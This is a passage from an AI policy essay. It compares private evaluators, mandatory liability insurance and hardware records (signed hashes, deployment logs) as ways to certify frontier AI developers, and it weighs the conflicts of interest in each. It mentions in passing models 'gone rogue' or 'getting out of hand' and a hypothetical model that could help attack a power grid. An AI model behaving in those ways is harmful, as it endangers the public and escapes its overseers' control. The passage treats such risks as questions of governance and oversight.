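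None of these rules removes an evaluator's desire for repeat business. Suppose an evaluator charges Calder a flat $2 million a year. If a strict report leads Calder to hire someone else for the next five years, the evaluator loses $10 million in fees, even though its fee never depended on the result.

To counter this, Ball would make leniency risky for developers too. If the government revokes a body's licence for negligence, every developer that body certified loses protection, so a careful company would avoid a body known to be lax. This is a useful deterrent, but the government may hesitate to use it against a body that has certified most of the industry, because revoking its licence would expose many companies to liability at once, including careful ones.

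Weil adds that a government would use evaluators because it lacks expertise, yet it would need much of that expertise to police them. This slightly overstates the problem, because investigating whether an evaluator ignored clear warnings is easier than writing good technical standards in advance. But the investigation may come only after a disaster.

Separating who pays evaluators from who chooses them would help more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. A regulator could then assign an evaluator to each company. This would reduce the competition that Ball wants, but evaluators could still compete for the regulator's approval.

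### Would insurers judge better?

Weil wants evaluators to answer to someone who loses money if the evaluation is wrong. He would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess the risk, using their own staff or outside specialists. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay claims. It could do both without judging a model's safety.

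Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to burn down the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. He thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. With frontier AI, many of the potential victims are neither customers nor users, so customer demand puts less pressure on developers.

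Insurers have most at stake in accidents they can afford to pay for. Suppose Calder has a policy with a $1 billion limit, and its model has two flaws:

| Flaw | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes deletes customers' data | 10% | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Can help attack a power grid | 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million | $5 million |

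The second flaw is ten times worse for society, but the insurer has ten times as much reason to find the first. Weil concedes that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that precautions such as better containment during tests often prevent both small and large losses. That argument holds for the Hugging Face attack, but less so for a filter against pathogen design, which would prevent few everyday claims.

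The best reply to Weil is that cyber insurers supervised their customers poorly even though their own money was at stake. An insurer can protect itself by excluding a danger from cover or lowering the policy limit, without making the model safer. Weil accepts that bearing risk isn't enough and relies on compulsory cover, adequate capital and making developers share the losses. Under those conditions, insurers would probably judge ordinary risks better than evaluators hired by developers. For catastrophes, an evaluator paid from a common fund seems better, because it would have less reason to please the developer.

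### The Trump administration's preference for liability

The Trump administration has also turned to liability, but as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

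On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that failed to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law on cybersecurity and product liability may be too weak for the government to use against harm caused by AI agents. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how courts should divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

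This policy conflicts with the full protection that Ball proposed. Bessent and Sacks want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products, but Ball's waiver would remove much of that responsibility from certified developers when a user causes the harm. Their argument doesn't rule out narrower protection, such as a presumption in the developer's favor that victims could rebut. But relying on existing law leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

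### Hardware records behind a certificate

Ball doesn't ask certified developers for hardware records, and neither California act requires them, but both approaches could include them. Ball would let private bodies develop their own monitoring methods, and SB 813 requires applicants to describe the technologies they propose to use.

Training records, signed hashes and deployment logs could support a certificate much as they could an evaluation report or an insurance policy. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so without a hash a certificate could soon describe an old version. Deployment logs could decide a lawsuit, for example if Calder's certificate required a filter and the logs showed that Calder had switched it off. A court would then have evidence for removing Calder's liability protection.

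Earlier proposals contain parts of this arrangement. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers check whether a deployed system has a certificate, and Petrie and colleagues designed hardware that signs test results. Both proposals were meant for regulators, not for courts deciding whether a developer should keep its legal protection. Weil suggests training compute as one basis for premiums and would have insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run. He doesn't explain how insurers would verify the compute figure, but he notes that they price workers' compensation on estimated payroll and correct the premium at the end of the year. Insurers could likewise base a developer's premium on estimated chip-hours and correct it using the actual figure.

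Ball's objection to compulsory monitoring would be weaker here, because developers could decide whether to provide the records in return for protection. But if developers can also choose their evaluator, those with something to hide will prefer one that doesn't ask for logs. The licensing authority would therefore have to require the same basic records from every developer that wanted the protection.
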